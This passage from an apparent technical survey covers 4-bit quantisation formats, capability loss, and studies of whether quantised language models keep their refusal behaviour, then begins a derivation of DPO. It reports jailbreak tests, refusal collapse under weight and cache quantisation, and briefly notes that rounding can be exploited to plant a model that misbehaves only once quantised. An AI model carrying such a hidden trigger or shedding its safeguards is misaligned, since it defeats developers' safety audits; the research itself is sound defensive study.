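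MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ in their scales. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, and the scale is a floating-point number that can take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also has one further scale for the whole matrix, which adds almost nothing to the size.

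For the block used earlier, the standard rule gives MXFP4 a scale of 0.125. NVFP4 can choose a scale close to 0.70/6, or 0.117, which places the largest weight exactly on the top level. Leaving aside the small error in the NVFP4 scale itself, the results are:

| Original weight | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| −0.33 | −0.375 | −0.350 |
| 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| −0.04 | −0.063 | −0.058 |

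MXFP4 does worse if the largest weight is 0.95. The rule still gives a scale of 0.125, so 0.95 corresponds to 7.6. The top level is 6, so the format cuts the weight to 0.75. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) propose doubling the scale whenever the largest value would land at 7 or above. The weight then becomes 1.0, which is a much smaller error, but the rest of the block is rounded more coarsely. The change needs no calibration data or new hardware, and it improved accuracy in 67% of the 4-bit set-ups they tried.

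Another remedy is to spread outliers across a block before rounding. A Hadamard rotation replaces each number in the block with a sum or difference of all of them, scaled to keep the block's overall size the same. The block (7, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5), which has no outlier. Rotating the inputs in the same way cancels the rotation's effect on the layer's output.

Rotation helps MXFP4 but can hurt NVFP4. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVFP4's small blocks already limit the damage from outliers, and its finer scale stores the largest value in each block almost exactly. Rotation gives up that advantage by spreading the error evenly. Frumkin and colleagues also found that rotation brought large gains for MXFP4 and, on average, none for NVFP4. Across their six models, the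 choice of rotation, scale and rounding method affected accuracy as much as the choice between the two formats, so a result for MXFP4 is hard to interpret without knowing which methods were used.

The floating-point grid seems to matter less than the blocks and scales. Egiazarian and colleagues replaced the floating-point values in NVFP4 and MXFP4 with evenly spaced integers. The integers did slightly better with NVFP4's blocks and scales, keeping 97.1% of the original model's average score compared with 96.1% for floating point, and slightly worse with MXFP4's, at 91.9% compared with 93.3%.

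### Activations and the cache

GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF are *weight-only* formats, which store the weights in few bits and generally keep the activations in 16. The hardware can multiply in 4 bits only if both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits. Activations are harder to round because they change with every input, so the program has to choose their scales as it runs. They also have larger outliers, some up to 100 times the average size.

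Quantising activations as well as weights can speed up a model where quantising weights alone does not. Egiazarian and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama with MXFP4 weights and activations on a B200, a data-centre GPU, and found it up to 2.2 times as fast as the 16-bit version, with gains across batch sizes. Single layers ran up to 3.6 times as fast, but the whole model gained less because its other parts do not benefit. On the same GPU, MXFP4 had up to 15% higher throughput than NVFP4, which is a reason to use it despite its cruder scales.

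*Cache quantisation* rounds the cached results from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 0.13 MB per token in 16 bits, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs 4.2 GB, nearly as much as the 4-bit weights. The 1 TB/s card has to read both the weights and the cache to generate each token, which lowers its maximum speed from 222 to 115 tokens per second. An 8-bit cache would raise the maximum to about 150. Rounding the weights further would help less as the conversation grew.

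### Training with the rounding in place

All the methods so far round a finished model. In quantisation-aware training, the model uses rounded weights during training and can learn to compensate for the errors. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Training therefore usually rounds the weights in the forward pass and ignores the rounding in the backward pass. The updates go to a high-precision copy of each weight, and the rounded weight changes only when enough updates have moved the copy past the midpoint between two rounded values. Because these copies must be kept, training needs as much memory as before, and quantisation saves memory only after training ends.

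Egiazarian and colleagues trained quantised models to reproduce the originals' token probabilities on about 93,000 examples. This consistently narrowed the gap with the originals for MXFP4 but did little for NVFP4, which had less to recover. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) applies rounding much earlier, during pretraining, and finds that training goes consistently better with NVFP4 than with MXFP4.

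Some developers now release models in 4 bits from the outset. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, store most of their weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, and Moonshot AI applied 4-bit integer rounding while training Kimi K2 Thinking, released the same year. Developers of such models test the 4-bit version. The 4-bit copies that people usually run on laptops are often made by someone else with a single command, and the published test results are for the 16-bit original.

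### How much capability a model loses

An 8-billion-parameter model loses little capability with weight-only quantisation down to about 4 bits, and clearly more at 3 bits. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics (GSM8K), knowledge across many subjects (MMLU) and exact instruction-following (IFEval). The sizes below are for the example model.

| Format | Size | Mathematics | Knowledge | Instructions | Perplexity |
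|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 GB | 77.6% | 63.5% | 78.9% | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 77.5% | 63.4% | 78.8% | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 78.2% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 GB | 78.5% | 62.8% | 78.7% | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 77.4% | 62.4% | 79.1% | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 73.2% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 GB | 68.3% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 8.96 |

The mathematics test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of just over one percentage point. The slight gains at 5 and 6 bits and the 0.2-point loss at 4 bits are probably noise, but the 3-bit losses of 4 and 9 points are too large to be noise. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, even the smallest file scored less than a point lower. A plausible reason is that one wrong token can spoil a long mathematics answer, whereas scoring a multiple-choice question only requires comparing the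 probabilities of a few given endings.

Perplexity rises steadily with every cut in size, even when the differences in task scores are only noise. It is sensitive to changes in the model but a poor guide to what the model can still do. Three 5-bit formats had the same perplexity of 7.43, yet their mathematics scores ranged from 75.7% to 79.1%.

Losses are larger when activations are also in 4 bits. Egiazarian and colleagues tested the same Llama model on mathematics, knowledge and two language-understanding benchmarks. They compared plain rounding with the best method for each format. For the two floating-point formats, the best method was their own combination of GPTQ, rotation and better scales.

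| Weights and activations | Average, plain rounding | Average, best method | Mathematics, plain rounding | Mathematics, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 78.9% | – | 85.1% | – |
| 4-bit integers | 73.1% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 79.6% |
| NVFP4 | 74.7% | 75.8% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| MXFP4 | 69.3% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 75.7% |

Plain rounding of both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. At 4 bits, no method came close to the original model's scores, and mathematics scores again fell by more than the average. Quantising the weights and quantising the activations each caused about half of the error. The losses in mathematics can be compared with those in Kurt's study, but the scores themselves cannot, because even the 16-bit versions differ by 7 points.

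Later work has narrowed these gaps. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) brings MXFP4 to within 1% of NVFP4 on average through better scales, though matrix multiplication takes 6% longer. Frumkin and colleagues kept the weights in MXFP4 but gave the activations 6 bits, and Llama-3.1-8B then matched or exceeded its 16-bit baseline. For this model, at least, 4-bit weights seem to do little harm to capability when the activations have a few more bits.

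Egiazarian and colleagues report that large models can keep 98–99% of their 16-bit accuracy in either floating-point format, while models below 8 billion parameters tend to lose more. They also report that Qwen3 models keep more than Llama models, in some cases over 99% in NVFP4. Kaya rounded only the weights and measured perplexity instead of accuracy, and found that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B both lost more than Llama-3.2-3B. Neither family is therefore more robust in every case.

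In "Scaling Laws for Precision" (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained many small models and found that quantising a model after training does more damage the more text it was trained on, relative to its size. Past some point, further pretraining would make the quantised model worse. A small recent model trained on trillions of tokens may therefore be harder to quantise well than an older model of the same size trained on less text. The largest models in the study had under 2 billion parameters, so it is uncertain where that point lies for current models.

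Most of these benchmarks use short English prompts, so they probably understate how much performance 4-bit models lose. Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested models on long inputs and found that 8-bit versions lost little performance, while 4-bit versions could lose a great deal, often more when the text was not in English. The loss varied widely with the model and the quantisation method. A 4-bit model's GSM8K score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will search long German contracts.

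### Answers that flip both ways

Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The quantised model gets 50 of those wrong, but gets 50 others right that the original missed. Both score 80%, yet 100 answers have flipped between right and wrong. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two groups, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip. Answers are most likely to flip on questions where the original model was almost undecided, because a small error introduced by quantisation can change the result in either direction.

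Kaya cites earlier work by Dutta and colleagues that found such flips in quantised models whose accuracy had stayed about the same, and shows that even 8-bit rounding causes them. Kaya gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, then had a judge label whether the rest of the reply complied. Rounding to 8 bits left perplexity almost unchanged and changed the overall compliance rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, but the label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models.

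The wording changed far more often than the label. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit replies were identical to the originals. In two of the models, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the original weights and got identical text every time, so randomness in the software did not cause the changes. The models always chose the most probable next token, so when two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny error could change which one was chosen, and the rest of the reply then followed from a different word.

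These flips can matter to someone replacing a model in a working product even if accuracy holds, since users will notice when answers that used to be right are now wrong. For a researcher, a handful of changed answers is not evidence of harm. It is more useful to run both versions on the same prompts and count the changes in each direction. A split of 50 to 50 suggests no overall shift, while 70 to 30 would be hard to attribute to chance. Kaya also runs an 8-bit copy as a control, to show how many labels change when capability has not. Roughly twice as many labels changed at 4 bits as at 8.

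## Whether a quantised model keeps its safety behaviour

People who quantise a model usually test whether the smaller copy still performs well, but not whether it is still safe. They assume that quantisation leaves the model's quality unchanged, and that a model that keeps its quality also keeps its safety behaviour. The results on capability largely support the first assumption, at least for 8-billion-parameter models with about 4 bits per weight or more. The second needs separate evidence, because a quantised model could answer exam questions as well as before and still respond differently to a dangerous request.

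### Stable quality and falling refusal

Kadadekar tested the shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each in a baseline version and several smaller ones. The quality scores measured how closely the models' replies matched reference texts in wording and meaning, and how coherent the replies were. A version counted as a *hidden danger* if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

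Nine versions met this definition, with refusal down by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. The GGUF versions did much better, except at 2 and 3 bits:

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate (judge's labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
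| GGUF, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

One of the six Q4_K_M versions failed the study's wider safety checks, so Kadadekar treats 5 bits as the lowest cautious choice.

The individual cases are less certain than the overall pattern. The range of 12 to 68 points comes from a different refusal measure than the judge's labels in the table. By those labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit case would fall below the 10-point threshold. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, the refusal rate from a search for stock phrases differed from the judge's rate by 65 points.

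The two largest falls, of 62 and 68 points, occurred in AWQ and GPTQ versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama whose quality scores had apparently improved. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which gives the same figures, attributes the improvement to degenerate, repetitive output that happened to score well. Quality had probably fallen too, but a developer who relied on the scores would have approved both versions.

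The second judge changed none of the nine classifications. It agreed with the first on 91% of refusal labels but only 74% of truthfulness labels, so the study is better evidence about refusal than about truthfulness. The study has one author and no human labels, and it covers only single English prompts and models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

Kadadekar also checked whether quality tracks safety across formats by correlating every quality score with every safety score for each model, which gave 36 pairings. In all 36, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. These differences between models could be due to chance, since each correlation rests on fewer than ten formats. If each sign were a coin toss, about 97% of pairings would be mixed across six models. But quality scores can only be used to judge safety if the two have a consistent positive relationship,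 and the study found no sign of one.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya also tested whether 4-bit rounding shifts refusal in one direction in the same three small models, using the 8-bit copies as a control. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of 562 requests in its original form and 24.2% at 4 bits. The label changed from harmless to harmful on 68 prompts and from harmful to harmless on 33. Human labels on a sample gave a larger increase of 19 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The two estimates probably differ because Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if it already contained harmful content, whereas Kaya, the only human labeller,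 also counted replies that had clearly begun to comply.

Another test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safeguards, and let the model begin its own reply. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of them in its original form and 35% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points. At 8 bits its compliance rate fell by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. Each of these two models shifted in one test but not the other, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either.

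The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but hardly changed on ordinary harmless requests. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in that style, which blocks some attacks and some legitimate users, but it has not become better at recognising harm.

Loss of capability explains neither result. Llama lost the least predictive accuracy of the three models at 4 bits but had the larger of the two shifts. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost more predictive accuracy than any other usable copy of that model but continued harmful replies no more often than the original.

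### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled errors

Rounding might change a model's refusals in a particular direction for two possible reasons. The model may react the same way to any disturbance of that size, or the direction may depend on which weights went up and which went down. To tell these explanations apart, Kaya built copies whose weights were off by as much as in the 4-bit version, but in a different pattern.

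The block of four weights used earlier to explain rounding shows how this works. Rounding changed the weights by −0.02, +0.03, 0 and +0.04. A mirrored copy reverses each error, a shuffled copy assigns the same errors to different weights, and a half-scale copy halves them:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Rounded | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
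| Mirrored | 0.14 | −0.36 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Shuffled | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Half scale | 0.11 | −0.315 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

Kaya did this to all the weights that the 4-bit version rounds, and also made copies with random noise of matching size. If only the size of the error mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and noisy copies should all have shifted the same way as the rounded one. They did not:

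| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Shuffled or random error, average of six copies | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the error. With the error at half scale, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its perplexity had risen by only about 0.5%. A developer checking perplexity would probably have missed the change.

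A simple explanation fits these results. A small change to a weight slightly raises or lowers compliance, and the model's behaviour reflects the sum of billions of these effects. Mirroring the errors reverses every effect, so the total changes sign. Shuffling assigns the errors to the wrong weights, so the effects cancel on average.

Random errors do not cancel out in every copy, though. Individual shuffled and noisy copies changed Llama's compliance rate by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so random errors can have as large an effect as real ones. All three shuffled copies of Llama complied less often, by an average of 4.8 points, which suggests that shuffling did not remove the whole cause of the change. Neither mirrored result differs significantly from zero, although each clearly differs from the result for real rounding. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of the errors matters,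 but six random copies per model are too few to show how unusual real rounding errors are.

Different quantisation methods introduce different errors, so they should affect the same model differently. Kaya found that AWQ raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.8 points but hardly affected Llama, while MXFP4 left Qwen unchanged and lowered Llama's compliance by 16 points. Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly. Q4_K_M's slightly larger size does not explain the result for Qwen, because plain rounding to the same 5 bits per weight raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

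Rounding error can also be exploited deliberately, by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it.

### Borderline prompts

Rounding mostly changes the output where the original model gave two options nearly equal probability. For refusal, we can measure how close the options were by the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between beginning a refusal and beginning a compliant reply.

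*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this idea on quantised reward models, which choose the better of two responses. If m is the original margin and σ the typical size of the change that quantisation makes to margins, the probability of a flip should be

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a margin of zero, 16% for a margin of σ and 2% for a margin of 2σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. General chat models acting as judges followed the same pattern less exactly. Qwen2.5-7B had 33% of its comparisons in this range and changed 6.4% of its verdicts at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-3B had 90% in the range and changed 37.6%. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) likewise finds that, for one decision model, the 16% of questions on which it was least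 sure accounted for 86% to 100% of flips, depending on the format.

Such symmetric noise can still change a refusal rate. Suppose a test has 100 borderline prompts, of which the original model narrowly refuses 80 and narrowly answers 20. If a quarter of each group flips, the model stops refusing 20 prompts and starts refusing 5, so it refuses 15 fewer overall. A weakly aligned model could lose refusals this way without any systematic push towards compliance. In Kaya's tests, the average change in refusal rate across the random copies was close to zero, so this effect must have been small there.

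Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a different account, based on 16 language models. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, quantisation turns a margin m into roughly c·m + b, where c is usually below 1. The factor c weakens every preference, while the offset b pushes them all the same way and so would produce a net shift even on a balanced set of prompts. The two accounts are compatible, since quantisation may shrink margins, shift them and add noise.

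*Sirius-Tiamat* also shows how much the choice of test matters. In its experiments, 4% of the items in one test set had a margin below 1, compared with 59% in a group of public test sets, and this accounted for much of the difference in flips under the same compression. Similarly, a refusal audit using blatantly harmful requests may show little change in a model that would shift on ambiguous ones.

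### Why audits disagree

*Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusal. Larger audits have not shown a consistent effect in either direction. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models and found that 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lower in seven. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

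Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the safety ranking of quantisation methods depended on the model. QUIK, which leaves some important weights unquantised, was the safest of three 4-bit methods on Llama-3.1-8B but the least safe on Mistral-7B. It kept Llama's share of safe answers at 93% and lowered Mistral's from 85% to 76%. Five linguists also labelled answers to 1,067 questions and judged 90.6% of the original Llama's answers safe, compared with 90.8% of the QUIK version's, so the model used to judge safety is unlikely to have failed to detect a decline.

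Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared several formats on Qwen3-4B, using 300 prompts per test. Together, the five audits give very different impressions of 4-bit AWQ:

| Audit | Models | Result with 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Five, up to 7B | Three refused 16 to 62 points less while quality scores held |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine | Harmful requests succeeded no more often in seven |
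| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Safe answers fell by 3.6 and 1.7 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Compliance with harmful requests fell by 3.7 points |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful continuations rose by 4.8 points in Qwen; no significant change in Llama |

The results disagree even for a single model. Kadadekar and Kaya both applied AWQ to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's version fell by 23 percentage points, while Kaya's version complied with jailbreak prompts only 1 point more often. The two studies used different prompts, and their models may also have had different rounding errors, because AWQ's output depends on the software and calibration text.

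Some tests also measure something other than refusal, because a model can recognise the safe option in a multiple-choice question and still answer a dangerous request. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama from which other researchers had removed the ability to refuse. It scored 73.9%, the same as the original, on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, but human labellers judged only 59% of its written answers safe.

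Multiple-choice tests of truthfulness have the same weakness. Agnihotri and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores hardly changed when they quantised Qwen3-4B. But the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 3 points higher at plain 4-bit precision, even though its share of repetitive, incoherent answers to harmful prompts rose from 3% to 42% and its score on programming problems fell from 41% to 9%. We therefore know little about whether quantised models write truthful answers.

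The breakdown also makes the smaller model's refusals hard to interpret. It appeared to comply with 78% of harmful requests at 4 bits, up from 57%, but many of those replies may have been useless. Qwen3-4B gives clearer evidence because it stayed coherent. It complied with 54% of requests to deceive someone, up from 43%, while its score for following explicit instructions fell by only 1 point. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 15% to 19%, but this difference is 13 answers in 300 and could be chance.

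Random sampling adds further variation. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it pick less probable ones more often. Prasad and Pal found that, for vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at a temperature of 1, even where the average success rate of harmful requests changed little. Quantisation and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Auditors who take one reply per prompt at a high temperature may therefore mistake sampling noise for an effect of quantisation.

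### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many models depends on a single direction in their internal activations. Quantisation leaves this direction almost intact. Kadadekar found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the original and quantised directions in every AWQ and GPTQ version examined, including those whose refusals had collapsed. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) had reported a similarity above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ models.

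A direction can stay the same while prompts move the activations less far along it. Kaya measured this distance at the point where the model starts to write. The distance was shorter in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B than in the original, as one would expect of a model that complies more often, and slightly longer in the mirrored copy. But it fell nearly as much in the MXFP4 copy and in a copy with random noise, and neither complied more often. The 4-bit Qwen's distance fell even more on the jailbreak prompts, where its behaviour did not change.

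Llama followed the expected pattern only loosely. The copy with doubled rounding error had the largest fall in compliance, yet its activations moved in the direction associated with less refusal, so measuring the refusal direction cannot replace reading a model's replies. Kadadekar also found that the neurons most sensitive to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that kept refusing.

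### Refusal when the cache is quantised

Serving software can also round the cache of earlier results, leaving the weights alone. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The refusal rates on AdvBench for four of them show that the threshold varies:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
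|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that Mistral-7B, when quantised to 4 bits, complied with 15.2% of the prompts it had previously refused (about 50 of the 520 tested), while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate fell by just over one percentage point, so about 44 other prompts must have changed from compliance to refusal. The result shows that many decisions changed, but not that the model became much less safe on average.

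Storing the cache in 8 bits can still weaken safety behaviour if the number format is unsuitable. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30% of its refusals with one common 8-bit floating-point format for the cache, about 150 times the loss under simulated evenly spaced rounding. This format uses five bits for the exponent and only two for the fraction, so it covers a huge range of values but stores each one coarsely.

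*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by the same researchers, reports that the collapse depends on whether the parts of the activations that carry refusal overlap with the outliers that the rounding must accommodate. Their remedy uses 20 prompts to identify which kind of failure a model is prone to, then gives more bits to the layers that need them. It takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no training. It recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and enlarged the cache by at most 7%.

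### Quantising with safety in mind

The simplest protection for weights is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. At 4 bits, using smaller blocks or giving some layers 6 bits did not help Qwen2.5-3B, and harmful continuations still rose by 4.1 and 8.0 points respectively. Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies, but neither explains why, so developers still need to test each quantised version against the original model.

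Kadadekar proposes a screen to decide which quantised versions need a full safety test. In versions that refused less, the remaining refusals began in more varied ways and ran longer. A score based on these changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and placed 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds on the same data. The screen also requires generating the model's replies to harmful prompts, so it saves only the work of judging them.

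Another approach is to change the rounding itself, because GPTQ and AWQ are designed to preserve each layer's output, not specifically to protect refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the quantisation objective, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantisation with a repair of the model's alignment. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) instead protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. It finds that quantisation reduces safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, which English-only audits would miss.

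Developers can also repair a model after quantising it. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches its safety behaviour, and Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, projects the quantised weights back onto directions associated with safety. Le's method depends on these directions being separate from general ability, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute. Projection also moves the weights off the 4-bit grid, so the developer has to round them again or store the correction separately.

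It may be better to make the original model less sensitive to errors in its weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, do this with a short extra stage after ordinary safety training:

1. Disturb one layer at a time, with random noise and with quantisation, and measure how much the loss on safety data rises.
2. Select the layers where it rises most.
3. Add a small random change to the weights in those layers, then subtract the same change from the original weights, and compute the safety loss both times.
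4. Move the weights towards whichever side had the lower loss, by an amount proportional to the difference, and repeat with a new random change.

Ordinary training lowers the loss at one setting of the weights. This procedure also lowers the average loss over nearby settings. For example, weights with a loss of 0.25 whose neighbours average 0.3 would count as better than weights with a loss of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.8. Each step tests only one random direction, so the method is too slow to replace ordinary training. However, Liu and colleagues report that a few steps at the end make safety more robust.

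Kaya's results suggest a limit to this approach. In those tests, random errors averaged close to zero but the real rounding error caused a shift, so a model that withstands random noise may still change under a particular quantisation method. Liu and colleagues use quantisation to choose which layers to refine, but they refine those layers using random changes.

Evidence on the largest models is scarce. Most audits of quantised weights cover models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the cache experiments has 72 billion. Large models lose less capability at 4 bits, but this is weak evidence that they keep their refusal behaviour, because in Kaya's study refusal shifted most in the model that lost the least capability.

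## How direct preference optimisation works

LoRA and quantisation reduce the resources needed to train or store a model's weights, whatever the model is learning. DPO simplifies the learning procedure. RLHF first turns people's preferences into a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a formula links the reward to the best policy, which lets a developer train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Deriving DPO requires a precise statement of RLHF's objective, a model of how people choose, and some algebra with logarithms (all natural).

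### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y), its reward. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a shorter form:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

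Models of this kind are older than language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace them to studies of perception and of how people choose between types of city transport. In one interpretation, a person perceives each option's score with a random error and picks the option that seems to score higher. If the errors follow a particular distribution, the formula above is exact. The formula still assumes that a single score per response can explain everyone's choices, which may not hold when people disagree.

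### What RLHF tries to achieve

RLHF looks for the policy that gives the highest average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

over the responses the policy writes. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving further.

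This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. The best policy, π′, is

π′(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
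|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 44% | 59% | 81% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Nobody can compute Z for a real model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible responses of just ten tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error, sampling responses and scoring them.

### Why the intractable term cancels

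Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to find the reward from the policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π′(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π′(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π′(B)/π₀(B))

The three-response example confirms this. With β = 1, the logarithm of the probability ratio is −0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z, or 1.33, but their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

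The same rearrangement shows why π′ is the best policy. Substituting the expression for r(y) into the quantity that RLHF maximises gives the average of β log Z − β log(π(y)/π′(y)) over responses drawn from π. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second, on average, subtracts β times the divergence of π from π′. This divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so the quantity is largest when π equals π′.

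### The loss, and one pair worked through

DPO now puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π′ and adjusts it until the preferences it implies match the ones people expressed. For a pair with a chosen and a rejected response, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

A reward model is trained with the same loss, with its two scores in place of the two β terms. Both the reward model and the DPO policy are trained as classifiers that learn which response in a pair people preferred. Zeng and colleagues point out that DPO's substitution drops the requirement that π be the best policy for some reward model, which is one reason DPO and RLHF can produce different policies.

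A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that partway through training, with β = 0.1, the figures for one pair are:

| Response | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −95 | −99 | −4 | −0.4 |

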